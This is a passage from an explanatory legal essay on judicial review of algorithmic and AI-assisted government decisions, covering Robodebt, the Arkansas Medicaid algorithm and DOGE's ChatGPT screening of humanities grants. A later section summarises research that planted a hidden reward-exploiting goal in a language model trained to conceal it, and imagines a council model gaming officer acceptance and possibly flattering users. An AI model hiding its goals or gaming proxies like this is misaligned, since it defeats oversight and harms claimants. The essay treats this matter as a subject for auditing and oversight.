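The Arkansas algorithm shows that a system can collect far more information than it takes into account. In 2016 the state began using it to set home-care hours under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Nurses had previously used their own judgment. Now a nurse asked each patient 286 questions, according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database, but only about 60 items affected the hours. The algorithm sorted patients using a kind of flowchart about twenty printed pages long, so it was a fixed-rule system. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32.

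The unused answers were available but had no influence. If they concerned optional factors, leaving them out was lawful so long as it was rational. If any concerned mandatory factors, the state could have tried to argue, as Australia's government did, that giving a matter no weight differs from ignoring it. But the Australian official had read one man's claims and decided they belonged in another process. In Arkansas, only the designers could have considered the unused answers, and they were thinking about patients in general. That might satisfy a duty to have regard to the severity of disabilities, but it could not satisfy a duty to consider what a particular patient had said.

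Some of the gaps were not deliberate. The software vendor used a version of the algorithm that took no account of diabetes. Fries found that this omission had worked against about 19% of beneficiaries, but he considered the choice of version defensible, and New York used the same one. The vendor also admitted that it had coded cerebral palsy wrongly, an error that affected hundreds of people. The state discovered that it was using the wrong calculation only when Fries worked out one patient's category by hand during a court hearing. The Markup (2020) reported that Arkansas moved to a new system in 2019 and that, according to De Liban, the new system's eligibility assessment cut off about 30% of people who had previously qualified.

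In De Liban's best-known example, one item on the assessment asked about foot problems, and the assessor recorded that the patient had none because the patient was an amputee. Arvind Salem also says, in The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, that the algorithm reduced the patient's care for this reason. Whether or not it did, the answer was true but left out the decisive fact, because the item had no place for it.

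This is a failure of availability, which a test of influence would miss. If an auditor changed the answer from "no foot problems" to "foot problems", the algorithm would respond as its designers intended. To find the error, the auditor has to compare completed forms with the patients or with the nurses' other notes. The assessor knew about the amputation but no longer set the hours. De Liban recalled nurses telling patients, "It's not me; it's the computer." Appeals weren't a dependable correction either, since only nine of the 196 people who appealed at one stage won. A language model that read the nurses' notes might have done better than the flowchart, since it isn't confined to a list of items. A surer remedy is to include space on the form for anything unusual and give a person the authority to act on it.

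### Proxies and unexplained correlations

A prohibited factor may affect the outcome through a proxy even when the factor itself is absent from the file. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, lists past health spending, location, unstable housing and employment status among the features that can make Medicaid systems discriminate indirectly. It gives the example of a widely used Optum tool that identified too few Black patients for extra care. The tool used past spending as a measure of need, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill.

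Race influenced Optum's score without anyone needing to treat it as a reason, because race affected spending and spending affected the score. Influence is usually the test for a prohibited factor, but it needs a limit. Savings differ between ethnic groups in many countries, yet section 2(a) of Dana's Act requires the council to look at them. A sensible limit is to ask whether the feature helps to answer the statutory question apart from its link with the prohibited factor. Savings do, but a postcode probably doesn't once the council has confirmed that the applicant lives in its area. Discrimination law has its own rules about unequal effects on groups, and may catch cases that this test lets through. Optum also made the more basic mistake of using cost as a measure of need, much as South Africa's bank check used deposits as a measure of income.

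Correlations raise a related problem even when no protected group is involved. Williams's *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* lists the use of correlation in place of causation among the challenges algorithms pose for public law. Suppose the council's model learns that people who apply on Sunday nights are less often eligible. The pattern is real, but nobody knows the reason for it.

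Requiring every feature to cause the thing it predicts would be too strict. A payslip does not cause a loss of income, but it is good evidence of one, and anybody can explain how it bears on Dana's own circumstances. Nobody can explain how applying on a Sunday night bears on them, and until someone can, the time of application belongs with spelling and grammar among the factors that the Act impliedly prohibits. Williams fairly warns against idealising human officials, who also act on hunches and prejudices and may even be swayed by their football team's results.

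### Relevance at the training stage

A model can pick up an irrelevant factor during training, before it receives Dana's file. Cobbe (2019), in *Administrative law and the machines of government*, argues that the rules on relevance apply to a system's training data as well as to the data it receives when making a decision. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, treat automated decision-making as a process that runs from commissioning a system, through choosing the training data and testing the model, to its use and effects. They want organisations to keep records at every stage. Problems often begin outside the model, in its purpose or in somebody's assumptions, which staff may not realise are worth recording.

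Suppose Dana's council trains its model on ten years of past decisions. Before Parliament passed section 3, officers routinely marked down repeat applicants. The developers now remove earlier applications from every new file, but the model has already learned to favour files that resemble those of first-time applicants, and an auditor who looked only at Dana's file would not detect this.

The Home Office used a machine-learning tool to help decide which planned marriages to investigate as possible shams. According to Legal Action Group's *Automated decision making risks to fairness*, freedom of information responses showed continuing concern about bias in the tool's historical training data.

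Information that is irrelevant to Dana's claim may still have a proper use in development. Developers who want to find proxies for ethnicity, for example, need data on ethnicity. Section 3 also limits what the council may consider "in deciding" on a payment, and those words do not obviously cover a vendor assembling data two years earlier. It is safer to say that an unlawful influence can enter during training, and that the breach occurs when the council relies on the result.

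### Whether prejudiced training text is a prohibited consideration

In 2026, Salem, a legal research intern at the Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy group, made a bolder claim about training. Commercial language models learn from vast amounts of online text, including Reddit discussions, and some of it is racist. Salem argues that racist remarks are common enough for training to build them into the model, so an agency that relies on the model is "in some respect" considering race, an improper factor under American law. He thinks this goes beyond the problem of proxies, because the model may be using concrete information about a forbidden factor instead of just inferring it.

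The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* raises this concern about SweetREX, a tool built mainly on Google's Gemini model. The Trump administration used SweetREX to review more than a thousand sections of federal housing regulations, and staff who disagreed with a recommendation had to explain why in writing. The government probably does not fully know how Google trained Gemini, so the paper argues that it could rely on an improper factor without finding out.

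A language model does not take a consideration into account merely because its training data included it. Similarly, reading racist pamphlets does not by itself mean that a judge considered race in a later case. Language models learn from racist text, but they also learn from arguments against racism, and developers train them further to avoid prejudiced outputs. If exposure in training counted as taking something into account, nearly every agency decision that relied on a language model would be unlawful, whether or not the model was biased.

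Salem does give an example of a model using what it was exposed to in training. Amazon built a model to rank job applicants and trained it on résumés that came disproportionately from men. It learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon tried to correct this, then abandoned the project because it could not guarantee that no other bias remained. But the evidence of bias was how the model treated résumés, and the training data only explained why it treated them that way. The model also learned its task from those résumés, so they could bias its decisions much more directly than Reddit posts in the training data could bias those of a general-purpose model.

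Salem also anticipates the objection that human officials may hide improper motives. American courts rarely probe officials' minds and focus instead on whether the agency followed a sound procedure. He would not extend that compromise to AI, arguing that courts tolerate human imperfection because they have no choice, whereas an agency can choose not to use a model. Officials also swear an oath and work under transparency and whistleblower laws, none of which apply to software.

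This argument is only partly convincing. An agency that gives up its model goes back to human officials, whose prejudices are no easier to rule out, and the staff who deploy a model remain subject to all the laws that Salem lists. His point about vendors is stronger, because their licence terms often prevent the government from seeing training data. An agency without that access can still test whether changing a surname changes the model's recommendation. Prejudiced training text is a good reason to run this test before relying on the model, but it does not show what the result would be.

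## Improper purpose

An official can weigh every relevant fact, ignore every irrelevant one, and still act unlawfully by using a power for an improper purpose. A purpose is what the official is trying to achieve, whereas a consideration is something the official weighs when deciding. Under section 2(a) of the invented Hardship Payments Act, Dana's council must look at her savings. The council's purpose is proper if it does so to judge whether she can pay her rent, but improper if it refuses as many poor families as it can so that they will move to another council's area, even if it bases each refusal on facts that the Act lists.

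### Milk prices and council homes

The leading English case began in the 1960s, when dairy farmers in the south-east complained that the price they received for their milk was too low. A statutory board bought the milk and set a different price for each region, and the other regions could outvote the south-east on the board. Under the Agricultural Marketing Act 1958, a committee could investigate complaints if the minister directed it to. The minister refused to do so, partly because people would expect him to act if the committee upheld the complaint.

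In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1968), the House of Lords held by four to one that the minister had acted unlawfully in refusing to refer a complaint from farmers to a committee. The governing Act appeared to leave the choice entirely to him, but Lord Reid held that Parliament had given him the discretion "to promote the policy and objects of the Act", which judges find by reading the Act as a whole. Avoiding political trouble was not one of those objects. The minister then referred the complaint to the committee, which sided with the farmers, but he declined to follow its recommendation.

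A lawyer could also describe the minister's fear of embarrassment as an irrelevant consideration. The two grounds often overlap, but *Porter v Magill* (2001) shows why purpose needs a separate check. The Conservatives had narrowly kept control of Westminster City Council in 1986. The council's leader, Shirley Porter, and her colleagues then adopted a policy of selling 500 council homes a year, half of them in eight marginal wards, because they thought homeowners were more likely to vote Conservative. The council had a statutory power to sell homes, but the House of Lords held that it could not use that power to win elections, and that Porter and her deputy owed the council about £26.5 million. Lord Bingham accepted that politicians may hope a lawful policy will win them votes, but Porter had adopted this policy in order to win them.

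A check of any single sale might have found nothing wrong, since the buyer could be eligible and the paperwork in order. An auditor, John Magill, first established the improper purpose by questioning the people involved and reading their internal papers, which took him about seven years.

### When an official has more than one purpose

Officials often have several aims at once, and judges have used at least three tests to decide when an improper aim makes a decision unlawful.

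Under the dominant-purpose test, a decision stands if its main purpose was proper. In *Westminster Corporation v London and North Western Railway* (1905), a council with power to build public lavatories put them under a busy street, with a subway that people could also use to cross. The House of Lords upheld the scheme because the crossing was incidental.

Under the but-for test, a decision is unlawful if the official would not have made it without the improper purpose. Australia's High Court used the test in *Thompson v Randwick Municipal Council* (1950), where a Sydney council tried to take more land than a new road needed so that it could sell the surplus at a profit. The court found that the council had acted unlawfully because it would not have tried to take the extra land without the prospect of that profit.

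The material-influence test is stricter, because a decision is unlawful if the improper purpose played a real part in it. In *R v Inner London Education Authority, ex parte Westminster City Council* (1986), an authority with power to inform the public ran an advertising campaign about government spending limits. It also wanted to persuade people, which the power did not cover. The judge held the campaign unlawful because that second aim had materially influenced the decision to run it.

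The choice of test can change the result of an audit. Suppose somebody at Dana's council, hoping to win votes, adds an instruction to the model's prompt to give residents of one marginal ward the benefit of the doubt. An auditor takes 1,000 payments from that ward, deletes the instruction and runs the files again. The model still recommends payment in 940 cases but recommends refusal in 60. On a but-for test, the improper purpose taints only those 60. On a dominant-purpose test, all 1,000 may be lawful, provided that the council mainly wanted to relieve hardship. On a material-influence test, all 1,000 are in doubt, because the wish for votes may have played a real part even where the result was the same. English courts have used both the dominant-purpose and material-influence tests without settling on one, so the auditor should report the instruction as well as the number of changed results.

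American judges combine two of these tests in free speech cases. In *Mt. Healthy v Doyle* (1977), a teacher had lost his job partly for talking to a radio station. Under the rule set in that case, the claimant must show that protected speech was a motivating factor in the decision. The public body can then escape liability by proving that it would have made the same decision without the speech.

### Whose purpose counts

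When an official uses an AI system, at least four things could pass for the purpose of the decision. They may all differ, as in this version of Dana's case:

- The official's aim: the officer who handles Dana's claim wants to relieve hardship.
- The instruction in the prompt: to deter fraud, a manager has told the model to recommend payment only where documents prove a sudden loss of income.
- The measure the vendor trained the system to maximise: the vendor rewarded the model whenever an officer accepted its recommendation unchanged.
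- A goal the model acquired in training: officers seldom questioned a refusal, because approving a payment meant more paperwork. The model therefore learned to recommend whatever an officer was least likely to question, which in doubtful cases meant refusal.

Dana's former employer has not yet confirmed in writing that she lost her job. The model recommends refusal and the busy officer agrees. The refusal does not relieve hardship, and because Dana's claim is genuine, it does not prevent fraud either.

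The legally relevant purpose is that of whoever holds the power, here the council acting through its staff. The officer's aim therefore counts, as does the manager's, because the manager wrote the instruction on the council's behalf. Deterring fraud is a proper aim under the Act, though an instruction this rigid could fetter the council's discretion. The vendor holds no power under the Act, so its wish for a high acceptance rate is not the council's purpose, even if that wish makes the product a poor choice.

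The acquired goal is the hardest to classify, and there is no settled law on it. A judge would probably find it easier to treat it as an irrelevant consideration than as an improper purpose, since an officer's readiness to object has no bearing on Dana's need.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In the American case *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the official's aim and the instruction in the prompt were almost the same. McMahon (2026) ruled on the April 2025 cancellation of more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history and literature.

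President Trump had ordered agencies in January 2025 to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as far as the law allowed. NEH's staff rated the grants awarded under President Biden for their connection with DEI and related themes. In March two men in their twenties arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Trump had just created. Neither had experience in government or judging humanities projects.

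One of them, Justin Fox, looked for more grants to cut among those that NEH's staff had not linked to DEI. He pasted the short description of each grant into ChatGPT and asked the same question, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He instructed it to begin with yes or no and add a brief explanation, in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI or know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, for an archive of Boston Pops concerts, and for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany.

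Fox copied the answers into spreadsheets that combined them with the staff's ratings. DOGE's lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. McMahon found that the government had ended 1,057 grants solely because this process had marked them as DEI. NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare any grant whose listed rationale showed no connection to DEI, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and DOGE sent out the cancellation notices under his name.

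McMahon held the cancellations unlawful on three grounds:

- Congress had given DOGE no power over NEH's grants.
- The government had breached the First Amendment by penalising viewpoints that it associated with DEI, and by penalising grant-holders for a perceived link with the Biden administration.
- It had breached the equal-protection guarantee in the Fifth Amendment by using race, religion, sex and other protected traits to select grants.

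Purpose was central to the judge's reasoning on free speech, although she did not name improper purpose as a ground. She found that every aspect of the process reflected "a single, unconstitutional purpose", which was to drive out a disfavoured viewpoint. In finding that DOGE lacked power, she added that DOGE had worked against the purposes Congress wrote into NEH's Act, which include supporting work on minority and tribal cultures. That is close to *Padfield*, except that the minister in *Padfield* held the power he misused. She did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the ruling is not an authority on "arbitrary and capricious" decisions.

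McMahon rejected as absurd the government lawyers' suggestion that any classification by viewpoint was attributable to ChatGPT. DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, so ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". Fox described ChatGPT's answers as an intermediate step, but the government could not identify one grant that he had spared after disagreeing with its answer. McMahon held that an AI system's classifications become the government's own for constitutional purposes when the government adopts them in its official actions.

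This makes the government responsible for ChatGPT's outputs without treating ChatGPT as having a purpose. McMahon suggested, however, that ChatGPT might have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to satisfy him. Nobody tested this. The breadth of the question could by itself explain many of the odd answers, because almost any cultural project relates somehow to diversity or inclusion.

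The accuracy of ChatGPT's answers also made no difference, because a more accurate model would still have served the same unlawful purpose. An accuracy test would have caught the mistake about the Boston Pops archive, but not the answer that flagged a documentary about the Colfax massacre, an attack on Black people in Louisiana in 1873. ChatGPT flagged the film because the massacre had affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed with that answer in his deposition, explaining that the film was "focused on a singular race".

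ChatGPT flagged a discussion series on the experiences of Chinese American veterans, but not a programme for veterans and others in West Texas. McMahon concluded that the difference was race. The descriptions also differed in other ways, so this accidental comparison would be weak evidence alone, but Fox's testimony and search terms such as "tribal" and "gay" supported the same conclusion.

The government said it also had proper aims, including reducing waste. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) quotes Cavanaugh's testimony that reducing the federal deficit was more important than the income people might have lost. But McMahon found no evidence that DOGE had compared the merits of any projects, and she did not accept that a project's focus on Black or Jewish people was related to waste.

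Having two improper aims complicates the but-for test. DOGE cancelled nearly every open grant from the Biden years, whether or not it had the DEI label, so a grant with the label might have been cancelled anyway. If a court applied the test to one aim at a time, the government could use each aim to excuse the other. The court should instead ask what would have happened without either. An auditor who deletes suspect instructions from a prompt one by one could make the same mistake, and should also try deleting them together.

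McMahon barred the government from giving effect to the cancellations, but did not order it to pay any money immediately. MTSU's encyclopedia entry *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that NEH has begun restoring the grants. Other courts need not follow a trial judge's ruling. The ruling is probably most vulnerable to appeal on jurisdiction, since the government argued, citing two Supreme Court emergency orders from 2025, that disputes over cancelled grants belong in a specialist court for money claims.

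### Looking for a goal that somebody planted

Fox's prompt revealed what he was looking for. A goal that a model acquired in training may not appear in any prompt, so an auditor may need another way to find it. To test whether auditors could find such a goal, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, planted one in a language model and asked teams to identify it.

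The planted goal was to get high scores from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Reward models can make systematic errors, which a language model can learn to exploit. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents describing 52 such errors, including a supposed tendency to give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the errors, and it also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents. They also trained it to conceal the goal when asked about it.

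Four teams had up to three days to investigate the model without knowing its goal. Three could examine its training data and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and it did not find the goal. A council that rents a model from a vendor usually has only the fourth team's level of access.

Even the three successes may not carry over to goals that nobody planted. The researchers taught the goal through documents that described it, so a team searching the training data could find a description in plain English. Dana's council would find no such document, because its model's habit of recommending whatever officers will accept came from thousands of small choices by officers, none of whom wrote it down. The teams also knew they were playing an auditing game, and the researchers knew the right answer.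 With an ordinary model, an auditor who finds nothing cannot tell whether the search failed or there was nothing to find, and one who finds something may be reading a goal into unrelated habits. Some teams used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, but whether those tools work on naturally occurring behaviour is a separate question.

### Whether software can have a purpose

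In most cases, the purpose that matters belongs to the people who hold the power, so an audit can look for improper purposes even if software has none of its own. Judges already work out the purposes of bodies that have no minds, such as councils. In *Porter*, the judges could infer the council's purpose from what its leaders wrote and did. In *Padfield*, Lord Pearce said that if all the apparent reasons favour one course and a minister takes another without explanation, a court may infer that he had no good reason.

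Evidence that software served an improper purpose can come from design documents, instructions and patterns of outcome. Sales warns that opaque algorithms are in tension with the rule on proper purposes, because it can be hard to tell why a system reached a decision. He expects litigants to rely more on the documents staff produce while designing a system, and on the training manuals that explain it to officials. In the humanities case, the spreadsheets had a column headed "Yes / No DEI?".

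Such documents are good evidence of a purpose when they record one, but people who know an aim is unlawful can avoid writing it down. Westminster's leaders first planned to sell homes only in the marginal wards. After a barrister advised against this, they extended the sales to the whole city so that they could still sell the number they wanted in those wards. An official could similarly replace a question about DEI with an instruction to flag "low-priority" grants, and supply examples that lead the model to the same choices.

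Patterns in a system's decisions can reveal a purpose that the documents leave out, though Sales notes that bias in an opaque system may be undetectable until it has made a substantial number of decisions. The greater difficulty is that a policy can affect a group without being intended to. Massachusetts once gave military veterans, nearly all of them men, priority for civil service jobs. The US Supreme Court upheld the policy in *Personnel Administrator v Feeney* (1979), holding that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because of" its effect on a group, and not merely "in spite of" it. If the council's model refuses more people in one ward, the reason may be that residents there have more savings. The pattern is much stronger evidence of an improper purpose if the files are otherwise alike, or if a manager had asked for fewer payments in that ward.

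The reply to the sceptic is weakest when nobody chose the goal. An auditor can still look for a goal in a limited, behavioural sense by checking whether a system finds another route to the same result when the first is blocked. The planted model exploited errors that its makers had never rewarded it for exploiting, which is better evidence of a goal than its habit of putting chocolate in every recipe. Suppose the council starts reviewing every refusal, and its model switches to recommending very small payments, which officers also approve without question. That would suggest the model had learned to seek acceptance and had favoured refusals only as a way to get it.

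The auditor can report this without claiming that the model wants anything, but should not call it an improper purpose in law, because nobody who held the power had that aim. However, if the council's managers read the report and keep the system because the wrongful refusals save money, they are themselves using the power for an improper purpose, which is to defeat the Act.

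## Irrationality

Suppose the language model at Dana's council misreads her savings of £140 as £14,000 and recommends refusal. The council has looked at a matter that the Act requires it to consider, and it has no improper aim. The mistake is in the reasoning, so the ground of review most likely to cover it is irrationality, which includes both absurd results and seriously flawed reasoning. A court may set aside a decision for such reasoning even if a better argument could have justified the same result.

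### From absurd results to faulty reasoning

Lord Greene's narrow test in *Wednesbury* and its best-known restatement both concerned results. In 1984 Margaret Thatcher's government banned national trade unions at GCHQ, an intelligence agency, and the unions sued. They lost on grounds of national security, but Lord Diplock used the case to define irrationality. He reserved the term for outrageous decisions, which offend against logic or "accepted moral standards" so badly that nobody sensible could have made them (Barker and Nagel, 2014, *Legal unreasonableness*). A court applying this test can ask only whether the outcome is indefensible.

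Accepted moral standards also change. Lord Greene took his example of the red-haired teacher from *Short v Poole Corporation* (1926), in which the Court of Appeal let an education authority dismiss all its married women teachers. Barker and Nagel find it hard to imagine an Australian court accepting that decision today.

English courts now examine the reasoning behind a decision as well as its outcome. In *R (Law Society) v Lord Chancellor* (2018), the minister had cut solicitors' fees in criminal cases with very large amounts of prosecution evidence, relying on officials' estimate of how much an earlier court ruling had increased spending. A minister may lawfully cut legal aid fees, and this cut was not outrageous in itself. But the High Court found the estimate so flawed that no reasonable minister could have relied on it. It held that a decision can be irrational if an important step in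 the reasoning has no evidence behind it, or if the reasoning contains "a serious logical or methodological error". A judge can therefore check whether the statistics behind a decision support it.

Australia's High Court confirmed in 2010 that illogical reasoning could be a ground of review, according to Mondaq's *Illogical and Irrational Decisions* (2010). The court went further in *Minister for Immigration and Citizenship v Li* (2013). Li, a cook, needed a favourable assessment of her skills to get a visa. She told the tribunal hearing her case that her assessment contained errors and asked it to wait while the assessors reconsidered. The tribunal replied that she'd had enough opportunity to present her case, and ruled against her. All five judges held that the refusal to wait was unreasonable. Three of them said that a decision is unreasonable if it "lacks an evident and intelligible justification",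 which lets a court ask whether it can find any good reason for the decision.

In the United States, the leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v State Farm* (1983). A federal agency had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts, then dropped the rule because manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court held that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone. An American court can check whether an agency missed a factor, and also whether its explanation contradicts its own evidence or is too implausible to be a difference of opinion.

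Canadian courts ask whether the reasoning behind a decision is internally coherent, and whether the facts and the law can support the decision. In *Vavilov* (2019), an official cancelled the citizenship certificate of a man born in Toronto to undercover Russian spies, relying on an exception for the children of foreign governments' representatives and employees. The Supreme Court held this unreasonable because the official had ignored strong signs that the exception covered only people with diplomatic immunity.

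### How Robodebt created a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a flawed step can produce results that look ordinary. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used software to look for past overpayments of social security benefits. The law based each person's benefit on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only an employer's total for the year. Justice Murphy described the process in the Federal Court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). If the tax office's figure did not match the income a person had reported, the system sent a letter asking for an explanation. If the person did not give enough information, the system spread the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's real income.

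In a simplified example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. She claims benefit only while she is out of work, and reports her income correctly. The full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$200.

| Fortnights | Income in each | Benefit due in each |
|---|---|---|
| 13 in work (actual) | A$2,000 | A$0 |
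| 13 out of work (actual) | A$0 | A$600 |
| All 26 (averaged) | A$1,000 | A$200 |

She received A$7,800 in benefits and was entitled to all of it. The system divides her A$26,000 by 26, records A$1,000 in every fortnight, and calculates that she should have received only A$200 in each fortnight out of work. It finds an overpayment of A$400 in each of those 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in all, and may add a 10% penalty.

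The error is the assumption that she earned the same amount every fortnight; the annual total and the division are correct. Applied consistently, the assumption would also have made her eligible for A$200 in each fortnight she worked, but the system checked only for overpayments. Averaging does no harm to someone with a steady wage all year, but ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* describes government data showing that almost no recipients with earnings had a completely stable income.

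### What the government conceded

Deanna Amato received a student benefit in 2012. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), the department wrote to her old address in 2018 demanding A$3,215.38, including a penalty. Even without the penalty, the alleged debt was larger than the A$2,882.20 she had received, because the department had counted a fortnight in which it paid her nothing. She learned of the debt only after the government had taken her tax refund. After she sued, the department obtained records from her employer and her bank and found that she owed nothing.

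The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reported that in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt, the penalty and the seizure of the refund were unlawful. The court's orders, which both sides had agreed to, identified the legal error. Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* quotes the court's finding that the official had no material capable of supporting the conclusion that Amato owed a debt. The conclusion was therefore "irrational, in the requisite legal sense". The error was in the reasoning, since a debt of about A$3,000 is not absurd in itself. A lawyer could also call it an error of relevance, because the government admitted that it had excluded the fortnightly income Amato had reported.

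Consent orders are weak precedents because no judge had to resolve a contested argument. A declaration in the later class action defines the error more exactly. A debt was invalid if the government relied solely on averaged tax data and had no other evidence that the person earned a steady income. An official with such evidence may still be able to use averaging.

A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, then investigated how the scheme had survived for so long. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces its overview. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of calculation would not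 change. By January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the new online system had debts based on averaging.

The government had asserted at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. It refunded what it had collected and paid A$112 million to settle the class action in 2021. Documents from the commission later supported a claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, so that claim never went to trial.

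### False facts and conclusions that do not follow

Unlike Robodebt, which made the same mistake every time, a language model can make a different mistake in each file and may state it as confidently as a fact. Coglianese's *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law* recounts that on New Year's Day 2026, Google's Gemini told users who had won two American college football games that had not yet begun, and it was right about only one.

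A false statement can make a decision irrational if the decision depends on it. In *SZRHL* (2013), an Australian tribunal disbelieved an asylum seeker partly because it wrongly thought he had not mentioned a false legal case against him when he first applied for protection. Barker and Nagel report that the judge held the tribunal's reasoning illogical because the error was not "peripheral". If the council's model wrongly says that Dana gave no explanation for losing her job, and the official refuses her for that reason, she has much the same argument. If the model gets her son's age slightly wrong, the decision probably stands.

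A model can also state every fact correctly and still draw a conclusion that does not follow from them. Suppose it writes that Dana has £140, a young child and an eviction on Friday, and then concludes that her need is not urgent. If the official adopts that text, a judge can see from reading it that the conclusion does not follow, much as a Canadian court would under *Vavilov*. An auditor can check thousands of recommendations in the same way without access to the model's internal workings. This tests only the reasoning the model wrote down, which may not be what produced its answer.

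Irrationality also limits the freedom to decide how much weight a factor deserves. Maddocks' *High Court decision on judicial review for legal unreasonableness* lists giving too little weight to a very important factor among the accepted kinds of unreasonableness in Australia. A model that refuses nearly every applicant with a relative nearby might therefore fail in Australia, even though help from relatives is an optional factor. Its refusals would be hard to defend when applicants are about to lose their homes and their relatives have no money to spare.

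### The same file and a different answer

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, usually choosing each piece partly at random from the likely candidates. The same file can therefore produce different recommendations on different runs. Operators can reduce the randomness, but small differences in how computers process a request may still change the answer.

Suppose an auditor runs Dana's file 100 times without changing anything, and the model recommends payment 70 times and refusal 30 times. If no reasonable official could refuse her, the 30 refusals are unlawful even though the other runs recommended payment. If either answer would be lawful, the legal significance of the inconsistency is less clear. Two officials can reach opposite conclusions on the same file without either breaking the law, and the council could argue that the same is true of two runs of its model.

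The comparison with officials who disagree is only partly right, because they can usually each point to something they weighed differently, whereas nothing in Dana's file or the council's policy distinguishes the 70 runs from the 30. *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era* (Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) quotes the Australian judge James Allsop, who treated inconsistency in the use of power as an aspect of "unfairness or arbitrariness". It also cites a lecture in which former Chief Justice Robert French asked whether rolling dice would be just as good as reasoned decision-making. In *Vavilov*, Canada's Supreme Court accepted that officials will sometimes disagree, but said that people can expect like cases to be treated generally alike, whoever decides them.

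The council can reply that people also vary for no good reason. An officer may be more generous after lunch, and courts do not quash decisions on that ground. But nobody can make an officer decide the same file 100 times with no memory of the earlier attempts, so claimants could never prove this kind of variation. Courts may tolerate it more for lack of evidence than on principle, and with a model the evidence is easy to obtain.

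No leading case settles the point. A court reviewing a single decision would probably uphold it if the result was within the lawful range and the reasons were sound, whatever the other 99 runs produced. Dana would do better to challenge the council's process. If the council knows that its model's answers split 70 to 30 over repeated runs on files like hers, but still runs it once and adopts the answer, it is letting chance decide a matter that Parliament left to its judgment. Deciding by chance is not always irrational. Some English schools draw lots when they have too many applicants, but they choose to do so openly and publish the rule in advance.

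The council can avoid most of the problem by having an official read the file and reach an independent view. It could also run each file several times and send split results to an experienced officer, since a split may mean the case is close. Adopting the majority answer would hide this. Removing the variation would not make the model rational either, since Robodebt was consistent but still irrational.

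### Overconfident answers and how to check them

Coglianese, an American professor of administrative law, compares general-purpose models to taxi drivers who have a confident opinion on everything. He asked ChatGPT whether the Environmental Protection Agency should tighten its limit for ozone, a pollutant. ChatGPT recommended cutting the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60 and offered plausible reasons. He argues that the agency could not lawfully adopt the new limit based on that answer alone. It would have to review the evidence on health, compare alternative limits and explain its choice.

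Coglianese's argument depends on whether an agency can validate the tool, meaning show that it works. If a tool performs the same narrow task many times, the agency can compare its results with real outcomes or with human decisions. An ozone limit is a single decision with no success rate to measure, so the agency has to support the limit with the kind of analysis it would have done without the tool. He gives the example of DOGE using a language model to find veterans' health contracts that did not directly support patient care. The model apparently flagged contracts for critical safety equipment. The employee who wrote the code later said he would never recommend that anyone "run my code and do what it says".

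Coglianese accepts government use of AI, and thinks an agency that deliberately refused a tool proven to outperform people would almost certainly be acting arbitrarily. That goes too far, because a tool can be more accurate than officials and still rely on a prohibited factor. He also describes models as predicting likely words without comparing the consequences of different policies, which is a weak foundation now that AI agents can gather studies and work through alternatives. A lightly edited version in The Regulatory Review, *Administrative Law and AI’s Overconfidence*, extends the warning to such agents. The argument about validation still applies to better systems, because an agency needs the analysis on its record whoever or whatever wrote it.

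Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, address how closely American courts should examine an agency's use of AI in making regulations. They work for Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, and propose three factors for judges to weigh together:

- How much room did Congress leave for value judgments? Courts should look harder at AI used under a broad power than under a narrow one.
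- Where in the process did the agency use AI, and for what? Drafting a rule calls for more scrutiny than finding a document.
- Does the subject affect people's rights or safety?

The first factor is the most surprising, because courts generally defer more to agencies with broad powers. Orbea and Froude reply that a broad power requires more value judgments, and that Congress gave those judgments to the agency. This would help fill the gap that the rules on relevance leave when a power is broad.

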